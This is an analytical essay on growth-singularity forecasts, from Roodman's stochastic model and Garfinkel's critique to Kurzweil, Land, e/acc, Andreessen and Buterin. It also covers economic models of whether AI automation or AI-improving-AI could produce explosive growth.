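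He preferred a second version, in which an old mode and a new one can help or replace each other. It needs only three modes, in which the economy doubles every 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The third mode would not dominate until 2020, but the economy's doubling time should already have been shrinking from about 15 years towards six. Instead, according to Roodman, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

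In this version each mode grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that another jump of that size would make the economy double every week or two, and thought this might happen within a century. Two earlier jumps are thin evidence for that forecast, and his data for the first are weak. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he calls the figures for foragers and early farmers pretty poor.

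Growth in steps does not rule out a singularity. If each mode is a hundred times faster than the last and goes through a similar number of doublings, it lasts only about a hundredth as long, so an endless series of modes would fit into a finite time. Hanson considered an endless series unreasonable, but thought one more mode quite possible.

### Curves with a date

Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at 2052, plus or minus ten years. They fitted a hyperbola with added waves that become shorter as the singular date approaches. The waves made the fit about four times closer but required three more adjustable numbers. To get the margin of error, they repeated the fit after adding or removing a few data points. They left out one of the eight versions, whose data ended in 1970, because its results differed greatly from the others. The margin therefore shows how far the date moves when a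 few points change. It does not cover two of their other fits to the same population data, which gave 2078 and 2079.

They also reported that population and the economy were heading for the same date. But they chose the dates for world output in advance instead of estimating them, and the early output figures were derived from population. Their independent economic evidence is American share prices. A curve fitted to the Dow Jones index gave a date of 2053 and had the index reaching 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The index first closed above 36,000 in 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024. That is a respectable forecast, but it isn't evidence for a hyperbola, because steady growth of 6 percent a year from 11,000 in 2000 would also have taken the index past 35,000 in 2020.

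Andrey Korotayev, a Russian anthropologist and historian, fitted hyperbolas to population and output in the 2000s. Roodman notes that such fits generally came without standard errors, so readers can't tell how precise the dates are. In 2018 Korotayev applied the same curve to two lists of turning points that begin billions of years ago, one based on Ray Kurzweil's book and the other by the physicist Alexander Panov. The curves reached infinity in 2029 and 2027. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because people who draw up such lists know recent history best and will include several events from the last century but only one or two from a distant geological era. When the listed events thin out in proportion to their distance from the present, they produce a hyperbola that reaches infinity around the present, whatever really happened.

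Yakovenko's 2025 study replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, after which population falls as fast as it rose. The actual population has already passed 8.23 billion and is still growing.

### Roodman's random histories

Earlier fits treated plagues, wars and lucky inventions as errors around a smooth curve. Roodman made them part of the process. In his model, with y for gross world product,

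growth rate of y = s y^B + δ + a random shock.

B corresponds to ε in the blow-up equation, s sets the overall pace, and δ is a steady gain or loss that does not depend on size. A shock has lasting effects because it changes y, which determines later growth. If somebody invents the wheel a thousand years early, the economy is larger in every later century and grows faster as a result.

Roodman estimated the constants from output since 10,000 BC and then ran the model thousands of times. In one batch of twenty simulations starting in 10,000 BC, one reached infinity by 3000 BC and others still had not by AD 5000. When he started from the real output of 2019, half of the simulated futures reached infinity by 2047, give or take 16 years. Other choices of data moved that median to 2041 or 2060. His estimate of B was 0.55, so growth speeds up with size, but less steeply than in Kremer's model.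 Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity avoidable, but the chance of avoiding it was practically zero.

He also tested how well the model predicts each period from earlier data alone. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, and all four values since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, high and low values would be mixed at random. These long runs suggest that neither the industrial take-off nor the later slowdown was just a chance fluctuation around an old trend.

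The slowdown is now large. On a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, output should have grown by about 6.5 percent in 2019 and should be growing by about 9 percent in 2026. Actual growth is around 3 percent. The predicted date has also moved, from a median of 2031 when Roodman used data only up to 2000 to 2047 when he included data up to 2019.

The same model gives very different results for other measures. For population alone, the median date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The model cannot reproduce the history of income per person, which hardly changed for thousands of years and then shot up. In a typical simulation, income per person reaches infinity by 6600 BC. Even if total output followed a single trend, its two components, population and income per person, did not.

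Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. When he added to his model natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated boom turned into a collapse. He concludes that self-reinforcing growth is unstable and could lead to either a boom or a collapse.

### Garfinkel's objection

In the same year, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that there had probably never been enough evidence for a long accelerating trend. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the figures up to 1700 anyway, the exponent that measures how the growth rate changes with population came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, where zero would mean ordinary exponential growth.

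He also looked at counts of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, which archaeologists use to estimate population on the assumption that more people leave more behind. These counts show bursts of growth in different regions at different times, often when intensive farming began there, and he found no clear sign of steady acceleration.

Garfinkel thinks growth is at least as likely to have changed pace once, over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution, as to have followed a single accelerating trend. Farming societies depended on muscle, wood and wind, and did almost no organised research. The introduction of potatoes and maize from the Americas, a one-time event, also contributed a good deal to the Old World's population growth after 1500.

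Paul Christiano accepted that the estimates between AD 1 and 1500 are too rough to reveal a trend, but replied that this removes only part of the evidence. Growth was slower still before farming, and it kept speeding up after 1500, where the data are better. A few exponentials joined together fit those later centuries badly and need more parameters than Roodman's model. Christiano also distrusted the radiocarbon counts, because people who take up farming change what they leave behind as well as how many children they raise. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the counts are useless for this purpose. He also answered, it seems correctly, that a transition lasting several centuries would produce the same acceleration after 1500, so the data from those years can't distinguish between the two views.

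In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is *proportional* to size. A singularity requires only that the growth rate be proportional to size raised to some power above zero. Garfinkel's range for that power excludes Kremer's value of about 1 but allows 0.1 or 0.4. It also allows zero, so the figures up to 1700 don't favour Roodman's view either. Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and was willing to believe that all of them are over.

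### What depends on one number

Christiano proposed a simple test of whether population growth sped up before the Industrial Revolution. The test applies the growth rate from AD 1 to 1700 to the previous 10,000 years. If that rate would have produced far more growth than actually occurred, growth must have accelerated. The table shows the results for the two estimates for AD 1, using populations of 4 million in 10,000 BC and 600 million in 1700.

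| Population in AD 1 | Growth from AD 1 to 1700 | Growth over the previous 10,000 years at the same rate | Estimated growth over those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 3.5-fold | 1,700-fold | 43-fold |
| 300 million | 2-fold | 59-fold | 75-fold |

With the lower estimate, growth was about twice as fast after AD 1 as before, but with the higher one it didn't speed up at all in nearly twelve thousand years. Both estimates are within the margin of error that Yakovenko's database gives for that date.

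Two accelerations are clear despite this uncertainty. Growth after 1700 was many times faster than any estimate of average growth in the farming era. Growth in the farming era must also have been faster than before it. If the population had always grown at the farming-era rate, the 4 million people alive when farming began would trace back to a single couple in about 44,000 BC, when people had already reached Australia. The record therefore rules out a single exponential for the whole of history, but it can't show whether the growth rate rose continuously between those two changes or stayed level and then jumped.

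The historical data is also a poor guide to what comes next. A slow half-century is consistent with both a continuous trend with random shocks, as in Roodman's model, and the end of a one-off transition. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, used the accelerating trend in his own arguments, but in his Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit". Christiano, who defended the trend against Garfinkel at length, thought continued acceleration was the most likely single outcome. But when asked whether history alone suggests that growth will soon take off again, he answered "maybe, maybe not".

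## How did accelerationist writers take up the idea?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on getting computers to recognise print and speech, is far surer than Christiano that growth will take off. He believes that technology speeds up by a general law, and he has predicted when the results will come. Accelerationists borrowed parts of this view and added their own advice. Some say people should speed technology up, and others say people should take control of it. Nick Land, the philosopher who influenced many of them, doubts that people have much control over how technology develops.

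### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil introduced the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and explained it more fully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that engineers use the best tools of one generation to make the next, so progress accelerates, and its overall rate doubles about every ten years. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A constant ten-year doubling time would give only about 15,000, but he also expected the doubling time to shorten.

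Nobody knows how to measure a year of progress, but Kurzweil's figures for computers are easier to check. He worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines, starting with those that processed the 1890 American census. The points curved upwards on semi-logarithmic paper, as Stine's speeds had. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

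Engineers had gone through five technologies in that time: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, and a new one took over as the old one reached its limit. Stine had made the same argument in 1961 about horses, trains and rockets, but Kurzweil's version is better. He measured all five technologies in the same unit, so he can't be accused of joining unrelated histories. He also explained the acceleration by pointing out that computers help engineers design computers, and that better computers attract more money.

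He still couldn't show that a sixth technology would arrive. He expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019 and to move to three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Engineers are still shrinking transistors, though more slowly, and much of the recent gain has come from graphics chips that run thousands of small processors side by side.

### A singularity without infinity

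Kurzweil put the mechanism into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a dollar buys, and N yearly spending on computing. With a and b as constants,

V = aW and dW/dt = bNV.

If spending stays the same, W grows exponentially at the constant rate abN. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of W. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth. It is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, because the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of W. He wrote that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

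His examples can suggest otherwise. He expected the next twenty years' worth of progress, measured at the rate of 2000, to take fourteen years, and the twenty after that to take seven. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book, that such reasoning quickly becomes absurd. If every block of progress took half as long as the last, the series would end by 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubled every decade, the first blocks would take about as long as in his examples, but later ones would shrink more slowly and the series would never end.

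| Twenty years' worth of progress | If each block takes half as long as the last | If the rate doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| Second | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| Third | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Fourth | 21 months | 3.4 years |
| Tenth | 10 days | 17 months |
| An endless series | Ends in 2028 | Never ends |

Since nothing becomes infinite, Kurzweil needed another way to date the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy as much computing capacity as all human brains combined. Spending a trillion dollars a year would then add a billion times that capacity annually. He judged this profound enough to call a singularity and set the date at 2045. With a threshold of a million times, the growth formula from his 2001 essay would have put the date about seven years earlier.

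Kurzweil also expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain in about 2023. He put that power at 20 quadrillion calculations a second. A leading graphics card that went on sale for $1,600 in late 2022 did about 80 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or several hundred trillion of the less precise kind that neural networks use. Per dollar, that is 50 to 400 times less than he predicted. Measured from his formula's figure for 2000, computing per dollar had doubled every 16 to 19 months. This is very fast, but he had expected the doubling time to fall below a year.

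The forecast about conversation, which seemed extravagant in 2005, has held up much better than the hardware forecast it was based on. AI companies spent billions of dollars on data centres instead of waiting for a brain's worth of computing to cost $1,000.

Kurzweil's equations assume that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. They leave out the main thing economists have learned about research since the 1990s, which is that keeping up the pace of progress can take more and more researchers. Bloom and colleagues found this with computer chips. Price had already pointed out that spending on science can't outgrow the economy forever. Kurzweil therefore has a good answer to critics who mistake the limit of one technology for the end of progress, but not to those who expect each new technology to cost more than the last.

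### Who chooses the milestones?

Kurzweil traced the acceleration back to the origin of life. In the 2005 book he plotted the time between major events, such as the first cells, the first humans and the invention of writing, against how long ago they happened. With both scales logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line.

Critics objected that he had picked the events himself. He replied that the line didn't depend on his selection, and showed a second graph that combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points were more scattered, but the trend was the same. A third graph used 28 clusters of events that the physicist Theodore Modis had extracted from such lists.

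This answers the charge that Kurzweil chose events to suit his theory, but it doesn't remove the compilers' shared bias towards recent events, which also undermined Korotayev's curves. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium, Kevin Kelly calls the singularity an illusion that will always seem about to happen.

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his own milestones. He fitted an S-curve to them and estimated that change had been fastest around 1990, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. In *The Singularity Myth*, he accuses Kurzweil of "para-science" for neglecting precise definitions, careful data checks and estimates of uncertainty.

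Modis's simplest argument concerns the "knee" of an exponential curve, the stage at which growth begins to look explosive. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argues that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and that the knee comes no later than about 13 percent of the way to the ceiling. At that height, the S-curve is already 13 percent below the exponential it started on, so the difference begins to show. Modis concludes that if technology has reached its knee, it can grow only about tenfold more.

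An exponential curve has no real turning point, and where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. Growth in computer speeds already looked explosive in 1965, and speeds have since risen more than 500 billion-fold. Modis is right that growth must reach a limit somewhere, but he can't tell where from how steep the curve looks.

Modis's forecast from the milestones is a better test. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* notes that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and finds none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone, which weakens the apparent support for his forecast. Smartphones spread after 2007, and both deep learning and a cheap method of editing genes took off in 2012, so a historian in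 2050 might well place a milestone in those years.

### Land and the runaway process

In the spring of 1994 Nick Land, a young philosopher at the University of Warwick, gave a talk called "Meltdown", according to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). The text mixes philosophy, computer jargon and science fiction, and begins with the earth "captured by a technocapital singularity".

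Land thinks markets and machines drive each other. Companies use machines to make money, then use the money to get better machines. If one stops, its rivals overtake it, so owners, workers and governments can't really steer the process. It needs people for now, but it doesn't exist for their benefit. Land writes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future," and he expects the process to get rid of people as machines become able to run it without them.

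"Meltdown" gives a timetable: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. Each gap is half the one before, from 256 years down to one, so the series converges on 2012, when no meltdown occurred. Land calls the curve logistic, but a logistic curve levels off, while this series has a finite-time singularity. He doesn't connect the dates to particular events or measurements.

He doesn't appear to have got any of this from the forecasters of 1960. His four references are to a critic of science fiction, the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, the novelist Don DeLillo, and Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology. He may have taken "singularity" from Vinge, who had used it at the NASA symposium a year earlier, but doesn't cite him. He also uses the word in ways that come from Deleuze and are unrelated to growth curves. Kurzweil, by contrast, presents himself as the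 successor of von Neumann, Good and Vinge.

Land (2017) states the theory more clearly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. A thermostat uses negative feedback, correcting every change to keep a room at the same temperature. He argues that capitalism runs on positive feedback, in which commerce and industry stimulate each other. "Its only purpose is itself," he writes, and people are its temporary host. Von Foerster had also thought in terms of feedback, but he wanted to build a system of negative feedback.

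Land predicts that people will have less and less time to decide anything, until their institutions can no longer respond. In 1955 von Neumann thought that human reactions still set the pace of most activities, but Land expects the process to outpace them. He recommends almost nothing because he thinks nobody is in a position to choose, though he does write that "the only way forward is through".

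Positive feedback doesn't always lead to runaway growth, and a feedback loop can break, as the one between food and population did. Nick Land has no figures to show that capitalism's loop is explosive, and income growth in the leading economies has not accelerated for over a century.

He defines his terms so that such evidence cannot count against the theory. Whatever speeds society up is capital, he argues, and whatever slows it down is outside interference. These definitions also let him "confidently" dismiss any left-wing accelerationism without looking at what its supporters propose.

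### The left and the missing future

The word "accelerationism" began as a criticism. The British theorist Benjamin Noys used it in 2010 for a tendency in French philosophy of the 1970s. Deleuze and Guattari, for example, had written of the need to "accelerate the process" of the market (Monoskop, an online encyclopedia of the arts and humanities, reprints the passage). Noys summed up the tendency as "the worse the better". These thinkers reasoned that if capitalism produces the forces that will destroy it, radicals should push it further.

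Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted the label in 2013 but rejected the idea that capitalism was accelerating anything important. Their *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* calls for a modern future that neoliberalism, the free-market politics dominant since about 1980, is "inherently unable to generate". They thought companies had given people slightly better gadgets every year instead of space travel and shorter working hours. They wanted the left to take over advanced technology, including automation and computer modelling of the economy, and use it for goals people had chosen. One of their models was Cybersyn, a computer network that Chile's socialist government began to build in the early 1970s to help manage state industry.

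Mark Fisher, a British critic who had belonged to Land's circle at Warwick, made a related complaint about culture. In *Ghosts of My Life* (2014) he asked readers to imagine sending a recent record back to 1995. He thought it would hardly surprise anyone, whereas the dance music of 1993 would have astonished a listener from only a few years earlier. Fisher blamed governments for taking away much of what had once given young musicians time to experiment, namely cheap rents, student grants and unemployment benefit. He called the result "the slow cancellation of the future", a phrase he had borrowed.

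Unlike Land and Kurzweil, these writers start by accepting that the promised acceleration stalled. They predict that progress will resume if people change how society directs it. Graeber had made a similar argument in 2012. Fisher's evidence, however, concerns neither output nor machines, and the result of his test depends heavily on who is listening.

Politics can't account for all of the flattening. Gravity determines the speed of a returning Moon capsule, and birth rates fell under both communist and capitalist governments. But politics affects what researchers work on and how many of them there are, and Jones attributed much of America's past growth to the rising share of researchers in the workforce. So a government that paid for more research could speed up growth for a while, but ideas would still get harder to find.

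### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 someone using the name Beff Jezos, later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on Twitter. The announcement puzzled people, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. In July 2022 the movement's founders explained their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture useful energy and disperse it as heat.
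2. Living things do this well, and intelligence helps them to find more energy.
3. Markets are a form of intelligence too, since they move resources to whoever makes most use of them.
4. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations.
5. People should help this along, and shouldn't let governments hold back new technology.

The first step applies a result from the physics of systems far from equilibrium well beyond the cases physicists have worked out. The fourth step doesn't follow from the first. A forest fire, for example, disperses energy much faster than the forest did, and it leaves less life behind. Even where physics does favour a change, the change may be extremely slow. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice.

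The fifth step moves from a prediction to a recommendation, but the fact that something tends to happen is no reason to want it. A reader commenting on the post gave the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that nature wants to recycle her nutrients.

The founders credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they hope to hasten an "asymptotic limit" that they call the technocapital singularity. They give no date or equation. "Asymptotic" could describe a hyperbola that rises to infinity or an S-curve that levels off, and they don't say which. They also don't discuss the reasons earlier forecasts failed, such as falling birth rates and costlier research.

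### Andreessen's fifty billion people

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helped create one of the first popular web browsers, brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) takes the "techno-capital machine" from Land but reverses its meaning, writing that it "works for us". He also adopts Kurzweil's law, and defines accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology forward so that the law comes true. He lists von Neumann and Buckminster Fuller among his "patron saints", along with Land and Kurzweil, but relies on none of the old growth curves.

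Andreessen begins with population. He argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He says rich countries are losing people and resources are limited, so growth has to come from technology. He adds that world population may already be shrinking, which is wrong. The rest of his argument is reasonable, and he comes closer than Land or e/acc to admitting why growth slowed.

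Later in the manifesto, Andreessen forgets this and writes that abundance will lead to "a lot more people", who will have more ideas and create more abundance. He says the earth could easily hold 50 billion people. This is Kremer's loop, which broke because people had fewer children as they became richer. Andreessen doesn't explain why even greater wealth would have the opposite effect.

Andreessen's target for energy use would produce too much heat, a problem Stine had noticed in 1961. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. An American uses energy at a rate of about 10 kilowatts, counting industry and transport. Fifty billion people each using a thousand times as much would release roughly three times as much heat as the earth receives in sunlight. Nuclear power, which he recommends, would avoid the carbon emissions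 but not the heat.

The manifesto is easier to defend as a recommendation. Vaccines, fertilisers and electricity have saved or improved billions of lives, and delaying such things does harm. But Andreessen treats almost every form of caution as an enemy, including work on existential risk, and calls preventable deaths caused by slowing AI "a form of murder". That assumes faster AI would save more people than it harms, which his opponents dispute.

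### Choosing what to accelerate

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen six weeks later with a 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism* (Fortune, 2023). He agrees that technology is usually good and that delaying it does harm, but he makes an exception for AI, which he considers fundamentally different from earlier inventions. He proposes "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Under this approach, people would put more effort into technologies that protect without giving anyone new power to attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software.

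Buterin's proposal needs no forecast of a singularity, so the failure of the old curves doesn't damage it. It does assume that people can tell useful techniques from dangerous ones early enough to favour the useful ones, which von Neumann denied. They often can't, since research on vaccines may also teach someone how to make a virus more dangerous, but an air filter is very hard to turn into a weapon. Von Neumann was also thinking of bans, which fail if one country ignores them, whereas a government can pay for air filters without anyone else's agreement.

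Three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, deny that people have even this much choice. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that somebody is bound to build AI agents that can fully replace workers, because such agents will be so much more useful than tools that only assist workers. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Fortune reports that one campaigner for a pause in AI called Besiroglu a traitor for moving to Mechanize.

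The profits from replacing workers would be enormous, and competition makes them hard to refuse. Vinge had made a similar argument against bans in 1993. History also offers some support, since people in the Americas developed farming and cities without contact with the Old World. But some inventions disappear or fail to spread. Tasmanians lost their bone tools, and no country has allowed doctors to clone people, though that might be profitable too.

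Luke Drago, a founder of another AI company, replied in *Technocalvinism* that the Mechanize essay amounts to saying that if you can't beat them, you should join them. Much like Buterin, he thinks societies can still influence which technologies come first.

Even if full automation is inevitable, that isn't a reason to hurry it, just as the certainty of death isn't a reason to die sooner. The founders need a separate argument that the benefits of early automation outweigh the risks of having less time to prepare, and their company stands to gain if people accept that argument.

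Their prediction addresses Alexander's explanation of why the acceleration ended. If machines could do every job, including research, the number of researchers would no longer depend on how many children people have. It would still be unclear how fast the economy would grow, because each discovery could take more work than the one before, even in fully automated laboratories.

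## Could AI restart the growth that stopped?

Kremer's loop between output and population broke when richer parents began to have fewer children. Computers might close it again. If AI can do research, anyone who earns more money can expand research by buying computers, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. That research raises output, and the extra output pays for more computers.

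I. J. Good expected machines to rapidly become more intelligent by redesigning themselves. This loop involves the whole economy, so it needs factories and power stations as well as clever machines. Economists can describe it with the equations they already use for human researchers.

### Computers in place of children

Let A be the level of technology, as in Kremer's model, and let K stand for everything that people can buy more of, such as factories, robots and the computers that run AI workers. Total output is

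Y = AK^d.

The power d measures how strongly output rises with K. If d is 1, doubling the number of machines and AI workers doubles output. If production also needs land or anything else in fixed supply, d is below 1.

Suppose people spend a fixed share s of output on more K and another fixed share on research. Then

growth rate of K = sY / K

growth rate of A = uY / A^β,

where u is a constant that combines the share spent on research with how productive research is. The equation for A is Charles Jones's, with spending on AI researchers in place of the number of human ones. As before, a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

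When K is large compared with A^β, K grows slowly and A catches up. When K is small, K grows faster. K and A^β therefore settle into a fixed ratio, which makes A proportional to K^(1/β) and output proportional to K^(d + 1/β). Putting that into the equation for K gives

growth rate of K ∝ K^(d + 1/β − 1).

This is the blow-up equation with ε = d + 1/β − 1. Growth accelerates without limit if

d + 1/β > 1.

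If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows down.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive the same condition. Using Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy, they put 1/β at about 0.32, so d must be above 0.68. The condition also applies to the old loop between food and population, where land's share of about a third left hardly any margin. Factories and data centres need much less land than farms for the same output, so d should be higher now.

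Two hypothetical economies are each growing by 10 percent a year when AI takes over the last human jobs. One has d = 1 and ε = 0.32, and the other has d = 0.6 and ε = −0.08.

| Years after full automation | Growth per year, d = 1 | Output, d = 1 | Growth per year, d = 0.6 | Output, d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 13% | 3.1 | 9.2% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 19% | 15 | 8.5% | 6.3 |
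| 30 | 37% | 213 | 7.9% | 14 |
| 40 | 330% | 1.8 million | 7.4% | 31 |

If d is 1, output would become infinite after 41 years and three months, so the economy would have to stop following the curve before then. If d is 0.6, growth slows forever, but output still rises 31-fold in forty years, an increase that took the world economy more than a century.

The starting growth rate matters as much as the condition. If the economy with d at 1 began by growing 3 percent a year, roughly today's rate, it would need about 120 years to reach 30 percent. For growth to explode this century, something would have to raise the rate sharply at the start.

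### From 3 percent a year to 30

Tom Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, as Roodman did, asked in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) whether gross world product might grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. At that rate it would double in under three years, compared with 23 years at 3 percent. He argued that AI could let people turn extra output into extra labour again, as they had before the demographic transition. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the chance of such growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Robin Hanson had calculated in 2001 that machine intelligence could raise growth from 4.3 percent a year to around 40 percent.

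Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped to found Mechanize, used the same 30 percent threshold. They thought growth could jump at the start because AI workers might be cheap to make. To test this, they held technology constant and asked how fast the economy would grow if investors could buy workers as they now buy machines. If labour contributes 70 percent of output, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when

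cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is now the share of income that people invest. They assumed that a human brain does 10^15 operations a second and that a dollar buys 2 × 10^18 operations. A year of human-equivalent work then costs about $15,000 in computing, and investing 20 percent of income, which is ordinary for a Western country, would be enough.

The calculation seems to contain an error. The formula requires the price of adding a worker to the stock, but $15,000 covers only one year of use. Their chips last three years, so the price should be about $45,000, and the share of income needed rises above 40 percent. Cheaper chips would make up the difference by about 2027 if prices keep halving every two and a half years, the trend they cite.

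The estimate of the brain's computing speed matters more. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second, which they accept is possible, each worker would cost ten times as much, and people could not reach the threshold even by investing their entire income. The cost estimate also leaves out the robot bodies that workers would need for jobs such as laying bricks or changing bandages.

### The slowest task

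Many economists doubt that AI would make growth explode, because growth also depends on the tasks AI can't do. If a drug takes one year to design and nine to test, a machine that designs it in an afternoon shortens the wait by only a tenth. In a 2018 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, automating research can produce a singularity, but essential tasks that are hard to improve can also hold growth down, even when machines do nearly everything else.

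The size of the effect depends on how many tasks are left to people, and on how well plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. Economists measure the latter by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, nothing makes up for a missing task, as extra wheels can't replace an engine. In the model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, suppose AI makes its own tasks almost free and people move to the fraction f that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

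(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 5% | 20 | 89 | 400 |

Even in the worst column, leaving a tenth of tasks to people makes output ten times as large, because everybody can work on that tenth. This is good reason to think that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not cancel the gains. But it assumes that people whose jobs are automated, such as accountants, can do the remaining tasks, and that there are enough computers to do the rest. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

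These gains also happen only once, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A tenfold rise means 26 percent a year if it takes ten years and 6 percent if it takes forty. Erdil and Besiroglu expect most of the rise to come late. Suppose σ is 1/2 and AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks every year. Cutting the share of tasks left to people from 50 percent to 25 percent takes 25 years and multiplies output by four, or 6 percent growth a year. Cutting it from 10 percent to 5 percent has the same effect on output but takes only five years, or 32 percent growth a year. If they are right, slow growth in the early decades of automation is no evidence against an explosion later, which makes their forecast very hard to test early.

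Energy, land and equipment could still run short. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other buildings cover only about 1.5 percent of the habitable land and that people use about a thousandth of the energy reaching the earth from the sun, so they see room for the economy to grow at least a hundredfold. But a hundredfold increase in energy use would release about 4 watts of heat for every square metre of the earth's surface. That would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, unless the energy came from sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that China's economy has grown about 10 percent a year for long periods and 15 percent in its best year. Growth of 30 percent would be twice that, but AI would be helping to build the factories.

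Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections in all, giving five of them a 10 to 33 percent chance each of preventing explosive growth and the other four 1 to 10 percent each. If the objections were independent, and the chances were 20 percent for each of the first five and 5 percent for each of the other four, there would be only about a 27 percent chance that none of them prevented explosive growth. They nevertheless put the odds of explosive growth at about even, given near-complete automation, because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. Whether machines got around most bottlenecks or ran into several would depend on how good they were at solving problems. This is plausible, but it makes their estimate depend heavily on how much intelligence can achieve, which they list as an open question.

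### AI that improves AI

The loop through the whole economy is slow because people have to build power stations and chip factories. A narrower loop could run on computers that already exist, if AI researchers improve the software so that the same chips do more research. Let S be the amount of research a company gets from a fixed stock of computers. Jones's equation then becomes

growth rate of S = uS / S^β = uS^(1−β).

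Growth accelerates if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and slows down if β is higher. These are the same three cases as in Good's chain of redesigns, since each doubling of S takes 2^β times as much work as the last. The loop would keep accelerating if AI software improved as readily as computer chips, where β is about 0.2, but would soon become very slow if improving it were as hard as raising productivity across the economy, where β is about 3.

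*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI that speeds up its own progress without any increase in human labour or computing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research also requires computers for experiments and data for training, so a shortage of either could slow progress in software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the feedback from AI improving AI does not by itself determine what pattern the growth would follow.

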